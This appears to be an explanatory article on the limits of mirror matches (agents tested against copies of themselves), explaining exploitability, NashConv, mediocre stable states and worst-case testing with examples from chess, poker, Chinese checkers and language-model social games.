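# What evaluating agents only against copies of themselves hides

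## What does a match between two copies of the same agent measure?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess engine, a poker bot, or a language model negotiating a price. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A policy can be a simple rule like "always play rock" or a neural network with billions of parameters, and it may involve chance, as a good poker player's does. Many tasks involve other players, so testing an agent on them requires opponents or partners, and the easiest to get are copies of the same agent. A *mirror match* is a test in which every player is a copy of the same agent.

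Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that once agents play far beyond human level, only other such agents can challenge them. A laboratory that has built only one such agent has only copies of it as strong opponents.

### Training on copies and testing on copies

Self-play training produces games that look exactly like mirror matches, and people often confuse the two. In self-play training, an agent plays current or past copies of itself and shifts its policy towards the decisions that won. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the loop behind AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. A search procedure looks ahead from each position and finds better moves than the neural network would pick unaided. The network learns from the resulting games, then guides the next round of search. Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves at the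 same pace as the learner. An agent learns almost nothing from a much weaker opponent because it wins nearly every game.

The same property makes the score of those games useless for measuring progress. A learner that plays its own current copy averages an even score throughout training, however much it improves. Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a guide for people who train game agents, explains that reward in an adversarial game depends entirely on the opponent's skill. In a small enough game, even the training stalls. *GameSmith* (2026) gives the example of Tic-Tac-Toe, where two good copies draw every time and the reward signal disappears.

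Developers commonly train an agent against copies of itself and then test it against other opponents. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, an agent that had trained only against itself won 90.1% of its test games against random play, 64.8% against a greedy strategy and 43.5% against a hand-written strategy named Smart. It did better against Smart than an agent that had trained only against Smart. This supports self-play as a training method, and the evidence comes from games against opponents that weren't copies of the agent.

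In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested Ataraxos, their program that learned by self-play to play Stratego, a board wargame in which each player's pieces are hidden from the other. They hired Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, to play it twenty times over three weeks, and paid him extra for every win and draw. They told him that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it for the rest of the series. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. No number of games between copies of Ataraxos could have shown how well it would play against him.

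### Why every policy breaks even against itself

A *payoff matrix* is a table with the same list of policies down the side and across the top. The cell where row *p* meets column *q* holds u(p, q), the average result for *p* when it plays *q*. The diagonal holds the mirror matches, where each policy plays a copy of itself.

A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain is always the other's loss. It is symmetric if both players have the same options and trading policies simply trades the results. Chess as such is not symmetric, because White moves first, but it becomes so when every pairing plays twice with colours reversed. (The chess project in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) does this in its test matches against the engine Stockfish.) In a game that is both symmetric and zero-sum:

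u(p, q) = −u(q, p) for any two policies *p* and *q*.

Put *p* in both places: u(p, p) = −u(p, p), and therefore u(p, p) = 0.

The argument holds for any *p*. A world champion scores zero against itself, and so does a program that moves at random. If the results are win rates, with a draw as half a win, the zero becomes 50%. Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength in chess, predict a result from the difference between two players' ratings, so the prediction for two copies is 50% whether their rating is 800 or 3,800. In their tables of Go programs, Balduzzi and colleagues print a dash on the diagonal, where a program's result against itself would add almost nothing.

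Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to write out in full. A win scores +1 and a loss −1, and each entry is the row player's average score per round.

| | Always rock | Always paper | Always scissors | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Always paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Always scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Uniform random** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays rock breaks even against a copy of itself, and so does one that picks each move uniformly at random. A match between copies therefore can't distinguish the two policies, but matches against other opponents can. Always playing rock loses every round to paper, while no policy can beat uniform random play on average. Two uniform players are in a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Two players who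 always choose rock are not, since either could switch to paper and win every round. Paper is the *best response* to rock, the policy that scores highest against that fixed opponent. An agent's *exploitability* is how much a best response to it scores above the value of the game under optimal play.

A mirror match also produces other statistics, such as the draw rate, but the draw rate is not a reliable measure of strength. Strong chess programs draw with themselves more often than weak ones do. In rock-paper-scissors, however, two copies of "always rock" draw every round, though that policy is easy to beat, while two uniform random players draw only a third of theirs.

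In competitive games, an agent's strength can therefore be measured only in matches against different agents, and even then it depends on the opponent. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares several training recipes for a card game. One recipe ranked first against all four outside opponents (a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models) but near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents.

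### When the players' interests are not opposed

The proof depends on the zero-sum assumption. Without it, the diagonal entries can differ between policies, so a mirror match does measure something, though often not what the tester wanted.

In a purely cooperative game, all players receive the same reward. In one such game, two robots meet in a corridor. They pass each other and score 1 if both keep to their right or both keep to their left; otherwise they collide and score 0. A robot that always keeps right scores 1 with its copy, as does one that always keeps left, but the two score 0 with each other. A robot that picks a side by coin toss averages one half with any partner, including its copy. Matches between copies therefore distinguish the coin-tosser from the other two robots, but the perfect scores overstate what those two can do. Those scores depend on a convention, an arbitrary agreement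 about what to do that works only if the partner shares it, and a copy always shares it. Researchers check for this overstatement with *cross-play*, which pairs agents from different training runs, methods or developers.

Most dealings between people, and between programs acting for people, mix competition with cooperation. The standard small example of such a mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version given in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), two suspects each confess or lie. If both lie, each serves 2 years. If both confess, each serves 7. If one confesses and the other lies, the confessor serves 1 year and the liar 8.

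In a mirror match of the prisoner's dilemma, each copy of "always lie" serves 2 years and each copy of "always confess" serves 7, so lying looks like much the better policy. But when the two policies play each other, the liar gets 8 years and the confessor gets 1. Confessing is the best response to either choice (1 year beats 2, and 7 beats 8), so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to confess, which is the worse of the two mirror-match results. Two copies of a policy with no randomness always make the same choice, so they never reach the outcomes where one suspect betrays the other. The test therefore shows how copies treat each other, but not how the agent treats a stranger or how it fares when a stranger treats it badly.

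The meaning of a score from a match between two copies of the same agent depends on the kind of game. In a competitive game, the score gives no information about the agent's strength. In a cooperative game, it can overstate the agent's ability. In a mixed-motive game, it describes only how the copies interact with each other.

### What mirror matches are good for

A match between two copies of the same agent is a poor measure of strength because the players are equally good by construction. Most of the legitimate uses of such matches rely on that equality, since any difference in results must come from something other than skill.

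A gap between the two copies' scores can come from a fault in the test set-up. If two copies play a few thousand games with seats alternating and one finishes well ahead, the software is treating them differently, for example by giving one less time to think or crediting wins to the wrong side. This check takes little effort and is worth running first, but it misses faults that affect both copies alike, because those leave the score even. To detect them, a tester needs a game with a known answer. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, had Stockfish play itself at equal settings to compare chess openings, and as a control they ran Connect Four with the same weak bot on both sides. Mathematicians have solved Connect Four, and under perfect play the first player wins only by opening in the centre column. Over 2,030 games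 the centre opening came out 22.5 points ahead, so the analysis could at least detect a large effect.

In simulated chess studies with 290 games per opening, the leading opening was truly the best of the ten only about 44% of the time, assuming that openings typically differ by about three percentage points. Repeating the original chess experiment with the same engine version and settings, but on a different computer and with a newly written program to run the games, changed the win and draw rates. A match between two copies of the same agent measures the agent together with its hardware, time limit and surrounding code.

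The first-move advantage is a more natural quantity to measure this way. The tester records the scores for each colour separately, and since both players are the same agent, whatever White scores above 50% comes from moving first. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, did this for chess and nine variants of its rules, with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, on both sides. In ordinary chess White scored 51.8% over 10,000 games at one second per move and 50.8% over 1,000 games at one minute per move. In "torpedo" chess, where pawns may advance two squares from anywhere on the board, White scored 56.8% and 54.0%. Ten thousand games were enough to measure White's advantage to within about a percentage point, but they did not measure how strong AlphaZero was. Nobody else played most of these variants, so the team had no outside opponents,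 and they acknowledged that this made it hard to assess the strength of each version formally. They brought in Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, to judge the play by eye.

The drop from 51.8% to 50.8% shows that even the seat advantage is not fixed by the game alone. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports 10,000 games that the program Obscuro played against itself, at five seconds per move, in Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board. White scored 57.5%, which the paper compares with roughly 55% for White in ordinary chess. The ordinary chess figure comes from a database of games by other players at other speeds, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

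### Werewolves against villagers

When a game gives its two sides different jobs, a match between two copies of a model can show which job the model does better relative to the other. Results from these games are also the easiest to misread.

He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, put ten language models through 22 social games. One is Werewolves, for six players. Two are secretly werewolves and kill a villager each night. By day everyone talks and then votes to eliminate a suspect. The village wins when both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win once they are at least as numerous as the remaining villagers. In the main tournament one model plays all the werewolves and a different model plays the whole village, and He and colleagues leave mirror matches out of the ratings altogether. They ran those separately. The werewolves' win rates when a single model filled all six seats were:

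| Model | Werewolves' wins against own copies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| Gemma3-27B | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% |
| Gemma3-4B | 77% |
| Gemma3-12B | 90% |

In the tournament, GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against villages made up of the other nine models, yet GPT-5-mini would rank last of the ten if we read the self-play results as a measure of skill at deception.

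The samples are small (60 deals for the mirror match and, by the tournament's schedule, about 27 games as werewolves), but a gap of 52 points is far too large for chance. Both figures can be right because the werewolves faced different villages. GPT-5-mini's villagers cast 77% of their daytime votes for an actual werewolf, compared with 39% for random voting, and they won 96% of their games against the other models' werewolves. Qwen3-1.7B's villagers cast only 16% of their votes for a werewolf, well below chance. GPT-5-mini's werewolves are very good and won 89% of their games against other models' villages, but they won only 37% against their own model's village because it is perhaps the best in the field.

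As a rough model, suppose the werewolves' advantage in any game is T + W − V, where T is the part that comes from the rules, W is the skill of the model playing the werewolves, and V is the skill of the model playing the village. In a mirror match, W and V belong to the same model, so if it improves equally at both roles, the result doesn't change. The werewolves' 37% win rate estimates the effect of the rules plus the difference between the two skills, and neither skill can be recovered from it. The zero diagonal also remains, because the village won the other 63% and a model that plays each side half the time against its copy averages exactly 50%.

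A game's built-in advantage for one role can outweigh everything else that affects the result. In Chameleon, where one player must bluff about a secret word that the others know, the bluffer won between 90% and 100% of mirror matches for every model tested, and the rules favour the bluffer even when all the players move at random. In Resistance, a game of hidden saboteurs that is balanced under random play, the saboteurs' win rate ranged from 15% for Qwen3-1.7B to 100% for Qwen2.5-3B, a spread that does come from the models.

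The 96% may also overstate how well GPT-5-mini cooperates with other models, because the tournament gives every seat on a team to the same model, so its village was four copies working together. Much of the village's success came from discussion. When He and colleagues replayed the same deals without the discussion phase, its win rate fell from 96% to 30%, and it was 22% when each player could reason privately instead. These games do not measure how well one GPT-5-mini villager would do in a village of other models.

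He and colleagues also used the mirror match as a baseline for testing prompts. They had GPT-5-mini play itself ten times, read the transcripts and write a strategy guide, which they gave to only one side. With the guide, the werewolves' win rate against unaided copies rose from 37% to 67%. With a guide that GPT-5-mini had written and revised from the rules alone, it fell from 37% to 18%. Because the opponent stayed the same, these changes can be attributed to the guides. He and colleagues expressly leave open whether either guide would have the same effect against a different model.

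## What can lie behind an even score between copies?

It is tempting to read an even score between two copies as evidence that the agent has no serious weaknesses. The reasoning runs like this:

1. Each copy plays to win, so it looks for weaknesses in the other's play.
2. Each copy is as skilled as its opponent, so it is well able to find them.
3. The score is even, so neither copy found any.
4. Therefore there are none to find.

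An even score doesn't show that neither copy found a weakness in the other. In a symmetric zero-sum game, two copies average 50% however they play, and copies that blunder and punish each other's blunders equally often also finish level. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pitted a team of language-model agents against an identical team at growing and cooking food in Minecraft. Around the fifth episode, one team pulled 26 points ahead, partly because an agent on the other team ran code that checked its own inventory for sweet berries instead of the field. In the seventeenth episode, the team that had fallen behind won easily. Games like these average out towards an even score, even though each one exposed a weakness.

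A tester could read through the games and find no blunder that either copy exploited. That would be better evidence than the even score, but only if a copy is good at detecting its own weaknesses.

Most game-playing agents don't look for the weaknesses of a particular opponent. A program like AlphaZero searches for the best move assuming that its opponent will reply as the program itself would. Looking for ways to beat one specific policy requires a different procedure, training a best response to it.

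A copy's equal skill doesn't help much in exposing an agent's weaknesses. Suppose a chess network wrongly rates a certain kind of position as winning for White, when Black has a refutation. The copy playing White heads for such positions. The copy playing Black uses the same network, so it avoids them, and if it lands in one anyway, it is likely to miss the refutation. The weaknesses an agent can recognise in an opponent are mostly ones it has already overcome, and its copy has overcome them too. Superhuman Go programs, for example, had a blind spot that much weaker opponents could exploit.

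### A perfect record against itself

In a large game nobody knows the right move in every position, so it is hard to say how much a mirror match misses. In a small one a computer can work out the correct result from every position and compare. Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling (2021), in *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games*, did this for two-player Chinese checkers on a 4×4 board with three pieces a side. The game has 320,320 states, and with perfect play the player who moves first always wins. They trained an AlphaZero agent by self-play for 50 rounds of 800 games and asked three things of it:

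- When it plays itself, how often does the game end with the correct result?
- When it moves first and the opponent may try every possible reply at every turn, what share of the resulting lines of play does it win?
- Across all the states of the game, including ones it would never reach, how often does it judge the position correctly and pick a best move?

The agent soon played flawlessly against itself. The first player won every game from the twelfth round of training, and from the eighteenth the agent correctly predicted the result from every position that came up. When tested against every possible reply, it won 98.0% of lines after 20 rounds and 97.6% after 40, so more training didn't bring it to 100%. An untrained network using the same search won 88.6%. The trained agent chose a best move almost every time in states that its own play could lead to, but it was less accurate over all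 states.

A 2% failure rate can understate the risk, because it counts lines of play and a real opponent can choose its line. The agent always plays the move its search visited most, so an opponent who knew one line that beats it could presumably repeat that line and win every game as the second player, even though the second player should always lose this game. Ahmad and colleagues wonder whether their test is too harsh, because self-play prepares an agent for sensible opponents and some of the lines the agent loses may begin with a poor move by the opponent. But the second player starts in a losing position, so it gives up nothing by trying odd moves.

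The agent itself did not try them. Late in training, its games against itself shrank to about five turns, close to the minimum, since the shortest possible win takes three moves. Ahmad and colleagues think that once the agent had learned that the second player always loses, every move as second player had the same value, so it chose among them more or less indifferently. Where a human in a lost position sets traps, this agent helped to end the game and so stopped testing the first player.

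Games between copies also reach only a small share of the possible states. Even when the opponent could make any reply, the agent's play after 20 rounds led to only 22,633 states, about 7% of the total. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes similarly narrow play in Nim, where players take turns removing objects from heaps. The paper distinguishes "champion" skill, which is winning from the standard starting position, from "expert" skill, which is playing well from any position. Through self-play, the agent in effect memorised a few crucial opening moves, which is enough to be a champion against a copy.

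### Four explanations

An even score between copies, with no obvious blunders in the games, is compatible with at least four states of affairs.

An even score between copies may mean that the agent plays close to optimally. Nine Men's Morris, an old board game about lining up pieces, ends in a draw when both players play optimally. *A Technique to Create Weaker Abstract Board Game Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an agent may also have learned only to aim for draws. Its tournament therefore included weaker opponents, which a good agent should beat.

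Both copies may be equally incapable, like two players who move at random.

The copies may share a blind spot. The Chinese checkers agent, for example, played well in nearly all situations but misjudged a few, whichever side it was playing.

The copies may also have settled into a routine that suits both sides. This differs from a blind spot because the agent may be able to play better, but nothing in its training pushed it to.

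### Routines that suit both sides

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, explained how such routines can arise. They trained a backgammon network by a deliberately crude method, in which a champion network played a slightly altered copy of itself. If the copy won nearly all of a few games, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's.

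Pollack and Blair described training of this kind as a second game, in which the challenger is a teacher who gains by exposing weaknesses and the champion is a student who gains by avoiding correction. The student can do this by getting better, but also by leaving the teacher little to examine, either by playing for draws or by always steering into the same type of position. In a game without draws, the two can take turns losing on purpose by making bad early moves. Such an arrangement can be a Nash equilibrium of the teaching game, however poor the play. They called these equilibria *mediocre stable states*. Their example from human education is a student who gets every answer right and thanks the teacher, in the course evaluation, for not asking harder questions.

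Ficici and Pollack (1998) put the term in the title of a paper on coevolutionary learning, in which the opponents also adapt during training. Researchers still cite the paper for this problem. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025), for example, cites it for equilibria in which both sides stop innovating. The effect also appeared in practice in the late 1990s, when Funes, Sklar and colleagues evolved computer players and put some of them online to play people. They had trouble with evolved players adopting a policy of "live and let live" towards each other. Over 22,494 games in two months, the programs' results against people improved only from 28% to 35%.

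Pollack and Blair thought backgammon was unusually resistant to mediocre stable states. It has no draws, and the dice keep leading play into unfamiliar positions. While the two sides' pieces can still hit each other, the chance of winning usually stays between about 15% and 85%, so an early mistake rarely decides the game and losing on purpose is difficult. Chess and tic-tac-toe have none of these protections. Mediocre stable states are therefore a bigger worry in deterministic games, and in any task where two agents can both do acceptably by leaving each other alone.

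### Progress and decline that the score doesn't register

An even score also hides change over time. Biologists call one version of this the Red Queen effect: predators and prey can both become faster while the share of prey that escapes stays constant. In *Tracking the Red Queen*, Cliff and Miller (1995) studied how to measure progress in simulated pursuers and evaders that evolved against each other. A flat success rate could mean that both sides were improving, that both were getting worse, or that neither was changing. They proposed testing current individuals against the ancestors of their opponents, since ancestors stay fixed. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) adds that even the ranking of agents within one generation can change drastically as their opponents drift.

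Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, recorded a steep decline in one player's performance while the score between the two players stayed even. The players, Pink and Green, move about a 10×10 grid and paint the tiles they step on, and whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. Pink and Green were separate neural networks that trained against each other, so this was not strictly a match between copies and their score didn't have to be even, but it stayed near 50%. Meanwhile, Pink's win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5% after 8,000 training games to 21.6% after 12,000.

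The end state that Singh describes as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow specialists can't have been one. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so an equilibrium policy would average at least 50% against any opponent, including a random player. Pink lost more than three-quarters of its games to random play, so Green could have raised its own score from about 50% to over 75% by moving at random. Green didn't learn this in thousands of training games against Pink, which is a clear counterexample to the idea that an equally skilled opponent will find whatever weaknesses there are.

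To prevent this collapse, Singh replaced Green with a random player in 20% of training games. Over ten training runs, Pink then beat the random player 77.1% of the time on average, with single runs between 55.7% and 93.9%. Because the random player was now both a training partner and the test, the result shows that Pink stopped losing to random play, not that it became robust against opponents in general. The collapse also comes from one training run and the recovery from ten, so nobody knows how often the collapse would recur without the fix. Both results come from one small game and one learning algorithm. One well-documented case is still enough to show that a score can stay near 50% while an agent's play collapses.

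An even score can also accompany better-than-random play. In one of the repaired runs, Pink won 49.9% of its training games and beat the random player 84.8% of the time. A lopsided score was no more reliable than an even one. When Singh fed the networks raw numbers instead of scaling them to a common range, Pink's win rate against Green reached 97–100% in training, but Pink then beat the random player in only 12.6% of games.

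Agents that play against copies of themselves can get better or worse against other opponents. The Minecraft agents in *PillagerBench* use GPT-4o, a language model whose weights stay fixed. They adapt by keeping notes between episodes on how the world works, what the opponents seem to be doing and which tactics to use next. Schipper and colleagues had a team play an identical team for 20 episodes and tested it against scripted opponents every five episodes. In Mushroom War, a harvesting contest, the average points difference against the scripted opponents improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 episodes. In Dash & Dine, the cooking contest, it fell from +3 to −5.2 after 20.

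Schipper and colleagues' explanation is that opponents matter less in Mushroom War, so any practice makes the team more efficient, while in Dash & Dine the best recipe depends on which crops the other side is growing or destroying. A team that has adapted to its copy is then badly prepared for other opponents. This is plausible, but another of their experiments fits it only partly. The team practised for five episodes against one scripted opponent, then faced either the same opponent or a different one. With a different opponent, it did about 4.8 points worse in Dash & Dine and about 4.0 points worse in Mushroom War, a small difference between the games, although the win rate dropped only in Dash & Dine. Each test after play between copies also rested on about 15 two-minute episodes per scenario, so the direction of the two results is more trustworthy than their size.

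### Telling the explanations apart

Each of four inexpensive tests changes one thing about the match between copies. The table gives the result to expect under each explanation.

| Test | Near-optimal play | Equal incapacity | Shared blind spot | Routine that suits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More search time for one copy | Little or no gain | Clear gain | Little gain if the search never looks there | Gain, if the search finds a way out of the routine |
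| Unusual starting positions, checked against correct results | Correct nearly everywhere | Wrong in many kinds of position | Wrong in one cluster of positions | Good on familiar ground, poor elsewhere |
| An older version as opponent | Beats weak versions, never worse than even with strong ones | About even with all of them, even the earliest | Usually wins | Even with recent versions, may lose to earlier ones |
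| A flaw planted in one copy | The other copy punishes it | The other copy often misses it | Punished, unless it lies in the blind spot | Rarely comes up, but punished if the game starts there |

Giving one copy more time to search mainly tests whether the even score reflects near-optimal play. If that copy wins clearly, the two can't both have been playing optimally when they scored evenly. If it gains nothing, the result is less informative, because both copies use the same network to decide which moves are worth searching, and the copy with extra time may spend it on the same wrong moves. The Chinese checkers agent considered 256 samples per move in training and 1,024 in the test against all possible replies, and it still had losing lines, even though the game was small enough to solve completely. For a language model that doesn't search, letting one copy reason for longer can serve the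 same purpose.

Starting games from unusual positions addresses the narrow coverage. The total score is again no help, so the tester has to check whether the side that should win does, which requires knowing the correct result for each position. In small games, a solver supplies these results. In *Evaluating AlphaZero in a Strongly Solved Game*, Karki tested AlphaZero on Chinese checkers, for which complete solutions exist up to a 6×6 board with six pieces a side. In larger games, a tester can use endgames with known results, or a much slower and stronger program as a referee, though a referee of the same design may have the same blind spot.

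An older version is the easiest outside opponent to obtain, since most training runs save copies along the way. Losing to one is strong evidence that the agent has declined or is cycling through strategies, and this test might have caught the Territory Paint Wars collapse. A win is weaker evidence of progress, because older versions come from the same training run and may never have learned to exploit the agent's mistakes. Pollack and Blair's backgammon network improved fairly steadily against its own ancestors over 100,000 generations, but at the end it still lost about 60% of its games to Pubeval, a moderately good program trained on the preferences of human experts. Adding a random player takes almost no effort and catches an agent that never learned anything or has forgotten how to beat poor play.

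A tester can check whether games between copies detect flaws by planting one. The tester alters one copy so that it makes a known mistake in a known kind of situation, such as never defending against a particular attack, and then plays it against the unaltered copy. If the score moves, games between copies can detect flaws of roughly that kind and frequency. If it doesn't, an even score between unaltered copies is not evidence that such flaws are absent. The tester can then start games in the situation where the altered copy makes its mistake. If the opponent now exploits the mistake, the earlier games never reached that situation. If it still doesn't, the opponent can't recognise the mistake and may well make it too.

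Detecting a rare flaw by playing copies against each other takes an impractical number of games. Suppose a tester plants a flaw in one copy that comes up once in a thousand games and always loses, in a game without draws. An opponent who knew how to bring about that situation could expose the flaw in one game. Against an unaltered copy, though, the flaw lowers the altered copy's score only from 50% to 49.95%, and the tester would need about four million games for that difference to reach two standard errors.

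## How is an agent's worst case measured?

A flaw that two copies of an agent would reveal only after millions of games can lose the agent its next game against an opponent prepared to exploit it. To measure an agent's worst case, a tester freezes its policy and searches for the opponent that does best against it. A computer can find this opponent exactly in a small game, but in a large one the tester has to settle for the best opponent that a limited search finds.

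### Best response, exploitability and NashConv

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Against a copy the player breaks even, as every policy does. An opponent who always makes the same move averages, per round:

- always rock: 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1
- always paper: 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3
- always scissors: 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2

The opponent's best response is to always play paper, which beats the player by an average of 0.3 per round. Mixing moves can't do better, because a mixture's average score is a weighted average of the scores for the individual moves, which are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. Under optimal play both sides average zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.3.

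For a two-player game in general, let *p* be the policy in the first seat and *q* the policy in the second, and let u₁ and u₂ be the two players' average results. Each player's possible gain from switching to a best response is:

gain₁ = max over p′ of u₁(p′, q) − u₁(p, q)

gain₂ = max over q′ of u₂(p, q′) − u₂(p, q)

*NashConv* is gain₁ + gain₂. It is zero exactly when *p* and *q* form a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, u₁(p, q) and u₂(p, q) cancel, so NashConv is the sum of the two best responses' scores. The tester therefore doesn't need to know the result of optimal play.

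Papers define exploitability differently. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) divide NashConv by the number of players. Two copies of the player above have a NashConv of 0.6, so their exploitability by this definition is 0.3. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) uses "exploitability" for NashConv itself, so a policy that almost always plays the same move in rock-paper-scissors scores 1.999, while dividing by the number of players would give about 1. A reader has to check which definition each paper uses before comparing their numbers.

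Exploitability also depends on the seat. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand even when both sides play optimally, so a first player who loses that much has no weakness. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) lists all 64 complete plans for each seat and finds an exploitability of 11/24 of a chip for random play and zero for an equilibrium.

### Exact answers in small games

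Once one player's policy is frozen, the other player faces a single-player problem. A computer solves it by working back from the end of the game. At each decision, it picks the action with the best average result against the hands the opponent might hold, weighting each hand by how likely the frozen policy is to have reached that point with it. The answer is exact, but the computer has to work through the whole game.

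This calculation takes about 30 millionths of a second for Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote software that completes it in under a minute for five games, each with between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. The standard software library ran out of memory on the same games. The calculation is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and far from feasible for the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰.

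Timbers and colleagues used exact values in Leduc poker to check how well a match result indicates an agent's worst case. They produced one agent with CFR+, an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium over many rounds of play against itself, and another with A2C, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm, using default settings. The scores are averages over 1,024 games.

| Agent | Against its own copy | Against the other agent | NashConv |
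|---|---|---|---|
| CFR+ | −0.094 | +0.72 | close to 0 |
| A2C | +0.05 | −0.72 | 4.78 |
| Uniform random | not played | not played | 4.74 |

Both agents scored near zero against copies of themselves, although CFR+ was almost unexploitable and the A2C agent was slightly more exploitable than random play. CFR+ won the match between them, but its margin understated the gap. A best response would win 2.39 per game from the A2C agent (half of 4.78), and CFR+ won only 30% of that. An equilibrium policy guards against exploitation but doesn't try to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, uniform random play only breaks even against "always rock".

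Matches against a fixed set of opponents can also make an agent look better than it is. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* warns that such matches can reward brittle agents, which take advantage of those opponents' quirks but remain exploitable themselves.

### Local best response in poker

No-limit hold'em is too large for an exact answer, so Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap substitute called local best response. It needs access to the bot's policy, meaning how often the bot would take each action with each possible hand, and it plays like this:

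1. At the start of a hand, treat every pair of private cards the bot could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the bot, look up how often it would have done that with each pair, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. Work out the expected winnings of each available action, on the assumption that nobody bets again afterwards.
4. Take the best action, or fold if none has a positive expectation.

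Let P be the pot, c the cost of calling, f the probability that the bot folds to a raise of size a, and w the chance of beating the hands with which it doesn't fold. The raise is then worth

f·P + (1 − f)·[w·(P + a) − (1 − w)·(c + a)].

Local best response looks only one action ahead, but it calculates the exact probability of each hand the bot could hold. Like any legal strategy, it can't win more against the bot on average than the true best response does, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the bot's worst-case average loss.

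Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and professionals regard winning 50 as a sizeable margin. Head to head, Slumbot and Act1 were within 20 of each other, which Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, describe as statistically indistinguishable. Local best response gave very different numbers, depending on which bets it could make and when:

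| Actions open to local best response | Won from Slumbot | Won from Act1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all four rounds | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bet sizes, all four rounds | 763 | 2,429 |
| Pot-sized or all-in bets, last two rounds only | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Each entry in the table is a lower bound, so the fair summary takes the highest for each bot: Slumbot can lose at least 4,020 per game and Act1 at least 3,302. Act1's true worst case could still be worse than Slumbot's, so Moravčík and colleagues are too confident when they summarise the difference as Act1 being 1,300 less exploitable. When local best response could bet from the first round, it won three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot. The table does show that two bots 20 apart in their match each lost more than 3,000 to an opponent with a one-step plan, over four times what they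 would lose by folding every hand.

Both bots were good at a simplified game. Like most programs of the time, they grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes, then computed a near-equilibrium for that smaller game. When they played each other, neither profited much from the details the simplification left out. Lisý and Bowling knew the designs of two older bots in detail, and could trace most of those bots' losses to the grouping of hands.

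The table also shows that a search can win less when it has more options. Local best response won 763 from Slumbot when it had 56 bet sizes in every round, but 3,763 when it had to call through the first two rounds and could bet only later. The search is greedy, so it bets early when it can, and Slumbot folds in hands where the pot would have grown.

*PokaiTrainer* (2026) reports the same pattern for two versions of an agent for competitive Pokémon battles, which differ in how they solve each turn. The two versions performed about equally against fixed opponents (51.7% over 2,048 games), but were 34 percentage points apart against a local best response with inside knowledge of the agent's policy.

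### Why failing to find a weakness proves little

Lisý and Bowling also tested Full Cards, a bot that distinguishes all hands but has only four actions in its model of the game: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or go all-in. Local best response, limited to the same four actions, lost 536 per game to it. The bot could still be beaten with those actions, since a full best response using them won 90 per game. Local best response won 2,403 per game when it could use other bet sizes in the last two rounds, which the bot had to round to a size in its model.

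Moravčík and colleagues' own program, DeepStack, recomputes its strategy at each decision instead of looking it up in a simplified game. Local best response lost at least 350 per game to it in every setting they tried. They say this doesn't prove DeepStack flawless, only that finding its flaws would take a better search. They also had 33 professionals play 44,852 games against DeepStack, which won by an estimated 486 per game. The professionals searched for weaknesses in a different way, so their failure is further evidence that DeepStack is hard to exploit, but none of them had more than 3,000 games in which to find a weakness.

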